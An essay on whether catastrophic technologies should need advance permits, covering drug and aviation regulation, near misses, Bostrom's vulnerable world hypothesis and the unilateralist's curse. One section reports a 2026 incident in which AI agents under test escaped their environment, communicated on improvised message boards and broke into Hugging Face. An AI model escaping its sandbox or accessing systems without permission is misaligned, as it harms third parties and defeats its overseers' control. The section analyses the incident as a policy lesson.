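# Governing Catastrophic Technologies Before They Cause Harm: The Case for Permission Systems and Its Limits

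## The argument for acting before harm, and its terms

Governments can regulate a dangerous technology after it has caused harm, or they can require a permit in advance. Manufacturers and builders used asbestos widely before people understood that it made them ill, and governments restricted it only afterwards. By contrast, a drug company in the United States or the European Union may not sell a new drug until a regulator has examined the trial results and approved it. Most products are regulated the way asbestos was, and for most of them the damage along the way is bearable. A number of philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers argue that this approach fails for technologies whose first serious accident could be too large to recover from.

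### Terms

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm so large that a society, or the world, could not readily recover from it or compensate for it. A pandemic that killed a third of the people alive would be such a harm. Even a small yearly chance of catastrophe can become substantial over decades. In *Public policy towards catastrophe*, the American judge Richard Posner (2008) cites the Corps of Engineers' estimate that New Orleans had a 0.33% chance of a disastrous flood in any one year, which comes to almost 10% over thirty years.

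Reactive governance responds to observed harm with rules, penalties and repairs, as when a town installs a traffic light at a junction after a fatal crash. Proactive governance, which lawyers also call ex ante regulation, acts on foreseen harm before it happens, as when a building code requires a house to have a fire escape. A permission system is a strict form of proactive governance in which the law forbids an activity until a regulator approves it, just as people may not drive alone until they pass a test. Permissionless innovation is the opposite default, under which anyone may build and release a technology unless someone shows harm. People launch websites this way, without asking an official.

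Most legal systems allow inventions by default and require prior approval only as an exception. Larouche and Yu (2025) explain in *Between Permission and Protection* that legislators therefore have to define what each exception covers, for example with a legal definition of "drug". For inventions that need approval, the priority is to avoid judging a harmful one safe.

Permissionless innovation also allows exceptions. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has written a book defending it, defined it on the blog Technology Liberation Front as letting experiments go ahead "unless a compelling case can be made" that an invention will seriously harm society. He wants that case to rest on evidence of concrete potential harm, not fear of worst-case hypotheticals, but the two are hard to tell apart when a technology's worst case has never happened.

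### The argument in five steps

Stated as premises and a conclusion, the argument for permission runs as follows.

1. Some technologies let a single developer, laboratory or state cause harm on a global scale.
2. Nobody can undo harm on that scale or compensate the people it strikes.
3. Reactive governance needs harm to learn from.
4. The institutions that now govern technology are mostly reactive.
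5. So some activities should need a regulator's approval before they begin.

The claim about single actors is empirical, and partly a forecast. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg sorted extinction risks by the number of people needed to set them off. They put the rough dividing line between "few" and "many" at a hundred thousand to a million people, and judged that many plausible risks fall well to one side or the other. An individual, a company or a military unit could start some of them, while others, such as climate change, need the population of a major power or of the whole world. The argument for permission is about the first group. The course team at AI Safety Fundamentals makes the same claim about AI, saying that a single well-intentioned organisation might be enough if it deployed a highly capable system that pursued the wrong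 goals.

Extinction is irreversible as a matter of fact, but for lesser harms someone has to choose a threshold and decide what counts as a loss, and those are value judgements. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that the dominant approach in the field defines existential risk as the loss of very large amounts of future value. In their view, this definition builds in utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions (roughly, that total welfare is what matters, that humanity should transcend its present form, and that the far future weighs heavily), which most people do not hold. Counting deaths or collapsed societies instead avoids part of this dispute, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

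Almost by definition, regulators who govern reactively need harm to learn from. How much harm they need is an open question, because they can sometimes learn enough from a small accident to prevent a large one.

The claim that institutions are mostly reactive is also empirical, and the direct testimony for it is suggestive but thin. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, civil society and companies. Several described present governance as highly reactive. In late 2019, months before Covid-19 arrived, one senior adviser said that the United States had rethought its approach to threats only after the September 11 attacks, and feared that the world would treat pandemic preparedness the same way. But Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through trusted contacts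 and referrals, and do not claim that they represent policymakers in general. Drug and aircraft regulation also show that legislatures can build proactive institutions when they choose to.

A critic can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because it also depends on two other assumptions. The first is a value judgement that lowering a small or unknown chance of catastrophe is worth a certain amount of money, delay and lost freedom. The second is an empirical claim that a regulator can tell the dangerous activity from the harmless one in advance and can stop the dangerous one. Rejecting either assumption is enough to reject the conclusion.

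### Jonas, Bostrom and Posner

The moral part of the argument owes most to the philosopher Hans Jonas. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility* appeared in German in 1979, but he had presented its core in a lecture seven years earlier. Jonas (1972) argued in *Technology and Responsibility* that older ethics dealt with acts whose effects were close in space and time, and assumed that people could not seriously damage the natural world. Modern technology has effects that spread, accumulate and often cannot be reversed. Each generation therefore acts in conditions that nobody has met before, for which "the lessons of experience are powerless". Jonas proposed a new imperative for public policy, that the effects of an action must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Because people's power to act had outgrown their ability to predict the results, he treated ignorance of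 the ultimate consequences as itself a reason for restraint. He also objected that elected governments answer to present interests, which leaves the unborn without anyone to lobby for them.

Jonas acknowledged that the duty to keep humanity going was hard to justify. Immanuel Kant tested a moral rule by asking whether everyone could follow it without contradiction, and a person can sacrifice the future to the present without contradicting himself. Jonas concluded that the duty could have only a metaphysical foundation, and near the end of the lecture he admitted that he did not know what modern thought could offer in its place. The 1979 book added a method, the "heuristics of fear". *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, divides this method into two tasks, using forecasts to make the consequences of a proposed innovation vivid and training ourselves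 to be moved by them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that some risks leave no opportunity to learn from errors. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. He called risks "existential" if they were both global and terminal, meaning that they would end intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its prospects. He considered a reactive approach to these risks "unworkable" and called for foresight and a willingness to take preventive action and bear its moral and economic costs. He doubted that we could rely on institutions and attitudes formed by car accidents, epidemics and ordinary wars to manage such risks.

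Bostrom's historical example is the first atomic explosion. At the time, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because people have to decide based on what they know at the time. A trial run could not have settled the question safely, because the feared ignition would have happened during the trial.

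Bostrom's reasoning is strict for extinction and loosens below it. Catastrophic risk, as defined above, includes disasters that leave plenty of survivors to hold inquiries and write rules. Trial and error is possible there, at an appalling price. An argument for licensing pathogen laboratories, say, cannot simply borrow the certainty of the extinction case; it has to show that the price is too high. (Bostrom himself later went further with the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the conjecture that some future invention could by default let civilisation be devastated.)

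In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner examined asteroid strikes, a hypothetical particle-accelerator accident, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism, and argued that cost-benefit analysis could handle even these. He complained in the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks* that the law was contributing little to controlling them. In *The Big One*, a long review of the book, the legal scholar Edward Parson (2007) explains its main tool, which infers a probability from what society already spends. It divides E, the yearly spending on avoiding a disaster, by L, the loss if the disaster happens. The ratio E/L is the yearly probability at which that spending would be about right. For a two-kilometre asteroid, Posner set L at $3 quadrillion (1.5 billion deaths valued at $2 million each) and E at about $4 million, which implies a probability of roughly 1 in 800 million. Astronomers'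 estimates were nearer 1 in 250,000, some 3,000 times higher, so he concluded that society should spend more.

Parson accepted the conclusion about asteroids but rejected the general method. The ratio identifies the best level of spending only if each 1% rise in spending cuts the probability by exactly 1%. If no measure can make a disaster less likely, the right amount to spend on avoiding it is zero, however large L is.

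The method was harder to apply to the accelerator, the case closest to a permission decision because the only evident way to limit the risk was to close or restrict the research. People feared that colliding nuclei might produce a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched. Most experts thought this vanishingly unlikely, but two laboratories' assessments put the upper bound on the yearly probability anywhere from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, depending on the assumptions. Parson showed that defensible changes to the figures could change the verdict on the machine from yes to no. He thought the decision depended on whether people want a society that puts prudence or knowledge first. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies risk, objected more bluntly in *Thinking about the indeterminate*, his 2005 review for Issues in Science and Technology, that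 nobody can tell which risks society neglects as long as their size is unknown.

Posner also proposed a "science court" of experts to review dangerous government research projects, which comes close to a permission system for science. *Risky Business*, a review in Slate, objected that people weigh risks differently and that only political negotiation can settle such differences.

### Three layers of defence

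Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide protection against extinction into three layers. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts. Once one has started, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or blocking recovery. For an engineered virus, prevention includes laboratory containment, response includes early detection and quarantine, and resilience includes isolated communities with stored food.

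The chance of extinction from a given risk is then a product,

p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe becomes global once it has begun, and e the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. With invented values of 10%, 50% and 2%, p is 1 in 1,000. Halving any of the three halves p. For a global catastrophe of any kind, extinction or not, the figure to watch is c × g.

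The argument for permission concerns the first layer, prevention, because a regulator who refuses a dangerous experiment lowers c and leaves g and e unchanged. Refusal is therefore most valuable where response is weak, as when damage is worldwide from the start or becomes so in a single step. The case for requiring permission is weaker where people can reliably contain an accident. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would usually spread a large enough budget across all three layers rather than spend it all on prevention, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out.

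Permits are best suited to preventing accidents, where people know the hazard and the operator wants to avoid it. They do not suit every danger that a small group can create, because regulators cannot list an activity whose danger nobody has noticed, and terrorists will not apply for a permit.

### Foresight or licences

People draw two different conclusions from these premises. The modest one is that governments should study dangerous technologies, monitor them and prepare. The strong one is that certain activities should require a licence. Much of the dispute about catastrophic technologies is over how far to go beyond the first towards the second.

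The US Congress acted on the modest conclusion in 2022, when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risks (RAND, 2024). An assessment does not restrict anyone's activities. Alarming premises can also lead to the modest conclusion. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* warns that terrorists could make pathogens worse than smallpox and that single countries could alter the climate, and it calls for global research, assessment, monitoring and guidance. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, reaches the modest conclusion despite uncertainty about the risks. It finds it unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly cause human extinction, but still considers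 efforts to prevent them strongly justified.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, takes a position in between. He argues that when harm is irreversible and regulators do not know its size or likelihood, they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later, as an investor pays for an option.

Other remedies need no licence. The AI Safety Fundamentals team lists slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities, deterring reckless deployment, giving rivals credible assurances, informing developers about the risks, sharing the gains and speeding up safety research. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* starts from the view that trying to eliminate catastrophes is often a mistake, and combines liability, regulation, risk-based taxes and insurance.

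Posner's tsunami example shows how someone can take a danger seriously and still reject the strictest measure against it. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), he supposed that a tsunami like the one in 2004 kills 250,000 people once a century, an average of 2,500 a year. Public education, warning systems and better emergency services would probably cost less than the losses they prevent. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but he expected it to cost more than it was worth except in the most vulnerable or least valuable areas. Advocates of licences for dangerous technologies must likewise show that monitoring and warnings would leave too much of the risk in place.

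## How regulation learns from accidents, and when it cannot

Reactive governance works in a cycle. An accident happens, someone traces it to a product or practice, investigators work out what went wrong, a legislature or agency writes a rule, and companies comply, which makes similar accidents less likely. Drug law and air-crash investigation show the cycle at its best, and in both fields it led to a permission system.

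### Two drug disasters

In 1937 American doctors were using a new drug, sulfanilamide, to treat streptococcal infections. Patients took it as a tablet or powder, and S.E. Massengill, a company in Tennessee, wanted to sell it as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a deadly poison used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell, but not for toxicity, which no law required. Massengill made 240 gallons of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" and began shipping it in early September.

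On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported several deaths to the American Medical Association, which identified the poison within days and warned the public. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard about the deaths on 14 October and assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. They searched thousands of sales slips and recovered all but about six gallons. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that the elixir they didn't recover killed 105 people, 71 adults and 34 children. At the same number of deaths per gallon, the full batch would have killed about 4,300.

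The FDA could seize the drug only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol. The drug contained none, so the agency charged the company with misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it.

A bill to replace the old drug law had already spent five years in Congress, according to the FDA's history of the period. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, eight months after the deaths came to light. Companies now had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and they could start selling it after sixty days unless the FDA objected.

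Thalidomide tested that law. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It is usually estimated to have caused severe defects, often missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 babies, about 40% of whom died around the time of birth. Doctors did not establish the link until late 1961. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted the safety data and kept asking for more. Each request restarted the sixty-day review period, and the drug never went on sale. But the company that hoped to sell it had given samples to American doctors, and the FDA counted 17 affected births.

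Congress again had a bill waiting, and passed it in 1962. From then on, a company needed the FDA's active approval and had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. Critics of drug regulation blame that requirement for much of the later delay in approvals. An accident can therefore get a law passed without having much influence on what the law requires.

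### Air crashes

Crash investigators sometimes need more than one accident to find a cause. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first model of jet airliner, broke up over the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers made dozens of changes to cover every cause they could think of, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. Investigators pieced together wreckage from the seabed. They also put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure to simulate repeated flights until the cabin split. The cause was metal fatigue, which none of the changes had addressed. Designers across the industry then changed how they built and tested pressurised cabins.

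Thousands of less famous investigations have followed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reported in one budget request that it was leading or supporting more than 1,000 domestic investigations. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a nearly fortyfold fall in risk.

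Accident investigations explain only part of the improvement, since engines, radar and training improved too. Aviation's rules were partly preventive: the United States has required licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft since 1926, and regulators used the lessons of each crash to set the conditions for later certificates. (Certification can also fail, as it did before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.) In both drugs and aviation, officials responded to accidents by demanding more proof in advance.

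### What the cycle needs

Drugs and aircraft share several features that made this learning possible. A catastrophic technology may lack any of them.

Regulation can learn from an accident only if the damage is bounded. The deaths from Massengill's poison stopped once inspectors had recovered the bottles, because the poison could not multiply. A virus that escapes from a laboratory can keep spreading even after the original flask is found.

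Survivors must also be able to act on what they learn. In 1937 the FDA, the newspapers and Congress were all still functioning normally. After a war or pandemic that broke down governments, survivors might know exactly what had gone wrong but be unable to prevent a repeat. Boyd and Wilson (2021) argue in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* that where governments cannot learn from experience at all, they need expert risk assessment instead.

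Then someone has to trace the cause. That was easy in Tulsa, where the victims had all taken the same labelled product within a few weeks. It took four years with thalidomide, even though the limb defects were otherwise rare, and decades with asbestos, because the diseases appear long after exposure. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from animals or from a laboratory accident, so governments cannot tell from the pandemic alone which of the two needs stricter rules.

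Accidents also have to recur for regulators to learn enough from them. A record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. An activity with a 5.8% chance of an accident each year has a 5% chance of running for fifty years without one (0.942^50 is about 0.05). Fifty safe years therefore rule out only yearly risks above roughly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence.

Finally, the regulator needs time between one accident and the next. Congress took eight months to act in 1938, which was fast, and it already had a finished bill. Even a quick legislature can be too slow for a hazard that doubles every few weeks or a technology that changes completely within a year.

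Meeting all these conditions still does not guarantee a good rule. FDA Commissioner Walter Campbell complained in 1937 that another drug, dinitrophenol, was still killing and blinding people after years of doing so. Officials knew the cause, but Congress had not acted. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear, Krawiec and colleagues, 2017) compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Some governments tightened standards or reorganised their agencies, while others took cosmetic measures that disguised inaction. *Policy Shock* recommends that governments set up standing expert bodies to investigate crises, so that they do not have to improvise an inquiry during a scandal.

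### A worked example

Suppose a technology has a 4% chance of a serious accident each year. The chance of at least one in fifty years is

1 − 0.96^50 ≈ 87%.

Now suppose that people survive every accident and learn enough from each one to halve the yearly chance of another, to 2%, then 1%, and so on. Over fifty years they should expect about 1.35 accidents, compared with 2 if they learned nothing. By the end the yearly chance is about 1.8% on average and will go on falling, although the accidents that lowered it caused deaths and damage.

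If the first accident ends everything, there is the same 87% chance that it happens within fifty years, and nobody learns from it. In the other 13% of cases, people reach year 51 without an accident and could easily mistake that for proof of safety, although the yearly chance of one is still 4%.

To keep the fifty-year chance of a final accident down to 1%, the yearly chance would have to be about 1 in 5,000 from the start, which is 200 times lower than 4%. People would reach that level after eight accidents if they could survive them, but if even one accident would be final, they have to reach it by foresight.

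### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that foresight was a poor way to achieve safety. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he attacked what he called "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything new until someone has shown it to be harmless. He argued that nobody can show that in advance, so the demand amounts to a ban on change. Change is also how people get rid of old dangers. A regulator who blocks a new pesticide because it might be harmful leaves farmers using the old one, which may be worse.

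He also argued that people become safer by making mistakes and correcting them. If many people try things independently and on a small scale, most errors are small, and each one reveals a danger that nobody had predicted. People also build up general skills and resources for coping with surprises. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), he and the anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that suppressing a risk in one place often just moves it to another, where people may be less used to handling it.

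Much of this is right. The Comet's engineers had tried to anticipate every cause and had missed the real one. But the elixir deaths fit Wildavsky's account badly, because the error taught chemists almost nothing. Ballentine points out that a few simple animal tests would have revealed the poison, and that medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. The deaths created the political pressure to make companies use knowledge that already existed.

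The standard reply to Wildavsky is that nobody can correct an unrecoverable error. His argument depends on trials being small and separate, so that everyone else can still learn from one failure. It does not cover a technology whose first failure could be global. But the reply applies only to the dangerous step, not to the smaller experiments that might come before it. A regulator who forbids those too loses the safest source of information. Drug regulators avoid this by letting companies test a new drug on a few volunteers before giving it to thousands of people.

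### Near misses

If a disaster would be too harmful to allow even once, regulators could try to learn from near misses, events with the same causes that happen to do little harm. Aviation shows how this can fail and how it can work. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington in bad weather descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots can report their own mistakes, with some protection from penalties, so that other airlines hear about them.

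People also tend to read near misses as successes. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011) describes an experiment in which business students, NASA staff and space contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped a check on a possible design flaw in a spacecraft. In one version the mission went smoothly, in another the flaw caused trouble and only luck saved the craft, and in a third the craft was lost. Participants praised the manager as readily when luck had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong.

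Governments can also fail to learn from near misses. The SARS outbreak of 2003 was a near miss for a coronavirus pandemic, and experts said so at the time. Boyd and Wilson note that New Zealand's pandemic plans, like those of many other countries, still focused on influenza until Covid-19.

Near misses may not be enough to prevent catastrophe, even when people heed them. If the technology with a 4% yearly chance of a final accident had near misses ten times as often as final accidents, and each near miss halved the rate of both, the chance of a final accident within fifty years would fall from 87% to about 33%. That is a large improvement, but a one-in-three chance of the end of civilisation is still unacceptable. Some dangers, like the feared ignition of the atmosphere, also have no milder version to learn from.

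### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction, on hacking problems. The agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. The harm was limited. The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" for the company and the world, so it is a useful case for studying how institutions treat a near miss.

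OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent posting on an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. It did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

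The two companies investigated themselves, OpenAI with help from the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI also invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. But their agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together in the attack. Redwood Research lists the agents' use of message boards since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, as out of scope.

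No government body investigated the incident the way the NTSB investigates a crash. In an article reported by Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal investigator that can compel documents and testimony. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a similar agency and mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

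OpenAI made the quickest changes. It paused part of the training of its newest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also told staff to pause the activity behind any of the most severe alerts unless they could show within thirty minutes that the alert was false. The break-in was only part of the reason. OpenAI had separately judged that an unreleased model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its own policy, and it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026).

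A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. Senator Andy Kim worried there that companies might never report many such incidents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, and his complaint lends some support to that worry. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

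California's attorney general is suing OpenAI under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, much as the FDA in 1937 had to rely on the meaning of the word "elixir". A court could order OpenAI to change its practices, but the suit would not by itself create a rule for other developers.

Congress had not passed such a rule either. In mid-September House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police" (quoted in Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 4 December *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on the most advanced models, all still proposals. The White House had meanwhile given developers until 31 December to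 hire external safety auditors.

It is too early to call this a failure to learn. Fewer than five months had passed since the break-in at Hugging Face, and Congress took eight months to act on the elixir deaths. But in 1938 legislators already had a bill they had argued over for five years, and 105 deaths pushed them to finish it, whereas the break-in killed nobody.

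## How one actor can cause harm on a global scale

The argument for permission systems starts from the claim that a single laboratory, company or state can cause harm on a global scale. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known account of how this could happen.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he thinks technology policy has not been especially careful or wise.

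Bostrom's main thought experiment is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. To persuade his colleagues to keep quiet, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the US government had closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway.

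After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies would fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody could build another bomb.

Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

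The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and he defines it by three features:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when states' vital security interests are involved.
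3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true. He considers it an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. (His own remedies, worldwide surveillance and much stronger global governance, go far beyond licensing.)

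### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom classes "easy nukes" as a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is likely to cause it. The easier attacks are, the less destructive each one has to be to cause mass destruction. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could use that year to make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

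In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. By the mid-1960s both the United States and the Soviet Union could have retaliated after a nuclear attack, partly because their missile submarines were hard to find. If some invention had made the submarines easy to track, each side would have had a reason to strike first.

Type-2b covers harms that build up from many small actions, for example if climate change warmed the planet by 15 or 20°C. No single actor can cause such a disaster, so it falls outside the argument for permission systems.

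Type-0 vulnerabilities are accidents that nobody foresaw. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they estimated would yield 6 megatons, or between 4 and 8 allowing for uncertainty. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the error was in this calculation and not in the earlier one showing that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

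A permission system would prevent only some of these harms. In Bostrom's Type-0 cases, people would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, because they would wrongly believe that the benefits outweighed the harms. A regulator with the same information would approve the project too, so a permit helps only if the review uncovers the mistake. Type-1 attackers will not apply for a permit, so a regulator can only restrict the materials and equipment they need. Permits look most useful for some Type-2a cases, such as a company that would profit from a risky release while everyone else bore most of the risk. They look less useful when the actor is a state, because it would be issuing the permit to itself.

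### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that n actors could each cause a disaster, and that each does so with probability p, independently of the others. Each refrains with probability 1 − p, so they all refrain with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If n = 100 actors each independently have a p = 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300 actors it is about 95%. When p is small, the risk depends almost entirely on n times p, so a million people with a one-in-a-million chance each pose about the same risk as a hundred with a 1% chance each. Restricting access lowers n, while deterrence and safety rules lower p. In the 100-actor example, cutting either to a tenth reduces the risk from 63% to about 10%.

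The formula overstates the risk if the actors' choices are linked. If all hundred would act in the same circumstances and in no others, the chance that anyone acts is still 1%. The formula also gives every actor the same probability of acting. People able to do great harm may be less inclined to do it than the average person, since they have usually spent years building careers that they would lose.

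### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning actors can cause a similar problem, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and that each will take it only if they judge it good for everyone. Some will overestimate its value and others will underestimate it. If the action is harmful, one person who overestimates its value by enough will still go ahead, even if the average judgement is sensible.

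In 1859, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two for hunting and reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical model, each actor's estimate equals the action's true value V plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so they do not lean either way. F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. A harmful action has a negative V, and an actor correctly judges it harmful if the error is less than −V, which has probability F(−V). The chance that at least one of N actors wrongly judges it good is

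1 − F(−V)^N.

If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, F(1) is about 0.84, so a single actor makes the mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor makes it rises to 58% with five actors and 82% with ten. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, twenty countries separately decide whether to cool the planet. With the same numbers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 97%.

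These figures also depend on each actor's errors being independent. Real governments and scientists read much of the same evidence, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The more their errors overlap, the further the risk falls towards 16%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should act alone less often, by enough to cancel the bias. They suggest three ways to do this.

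The obvious remedy is for people to pool their information and reasoning before deciding. But they may not know who else faces the choice, the information itself may be dangerous, or they may still disagree after sharing everything.

They can instead correct for the bias privately, as experienced bidders do at auctions, where the winner is often whoever most overestimated the item. Each person asks what the action is probably worth if everyone else has judged it bad. In the paper's example, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, each of four people should act only if their estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. For an action with a true value of −1, this lowers the chance that somebody goes ahead from 50% to about 9%. An action worth +1 still happens 94% of the time, so the caution seldom prevents it. According to the paper, real people probably couldn't do such calculations, since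 values seldom come as neat numbers.

Finally, people can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to one person or a vote. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would reduce the risk to one person's error rate, 16%. With five voters, a majority would wrongly approve the action only 3% of the time. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines, which they did at the Asilomar conference in 1975.

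A licensing authority can also keep individuals from making the decision alone. But if each country has its own authority, the curse applies to states instead, because the most optimistic government will approve the project first. The curse also works in reverse when any one of several bodies can block a project. If five agencies with the same spread of errors each had a veto over a project worth +1, at least one would wrongly veto it 58% of the time.

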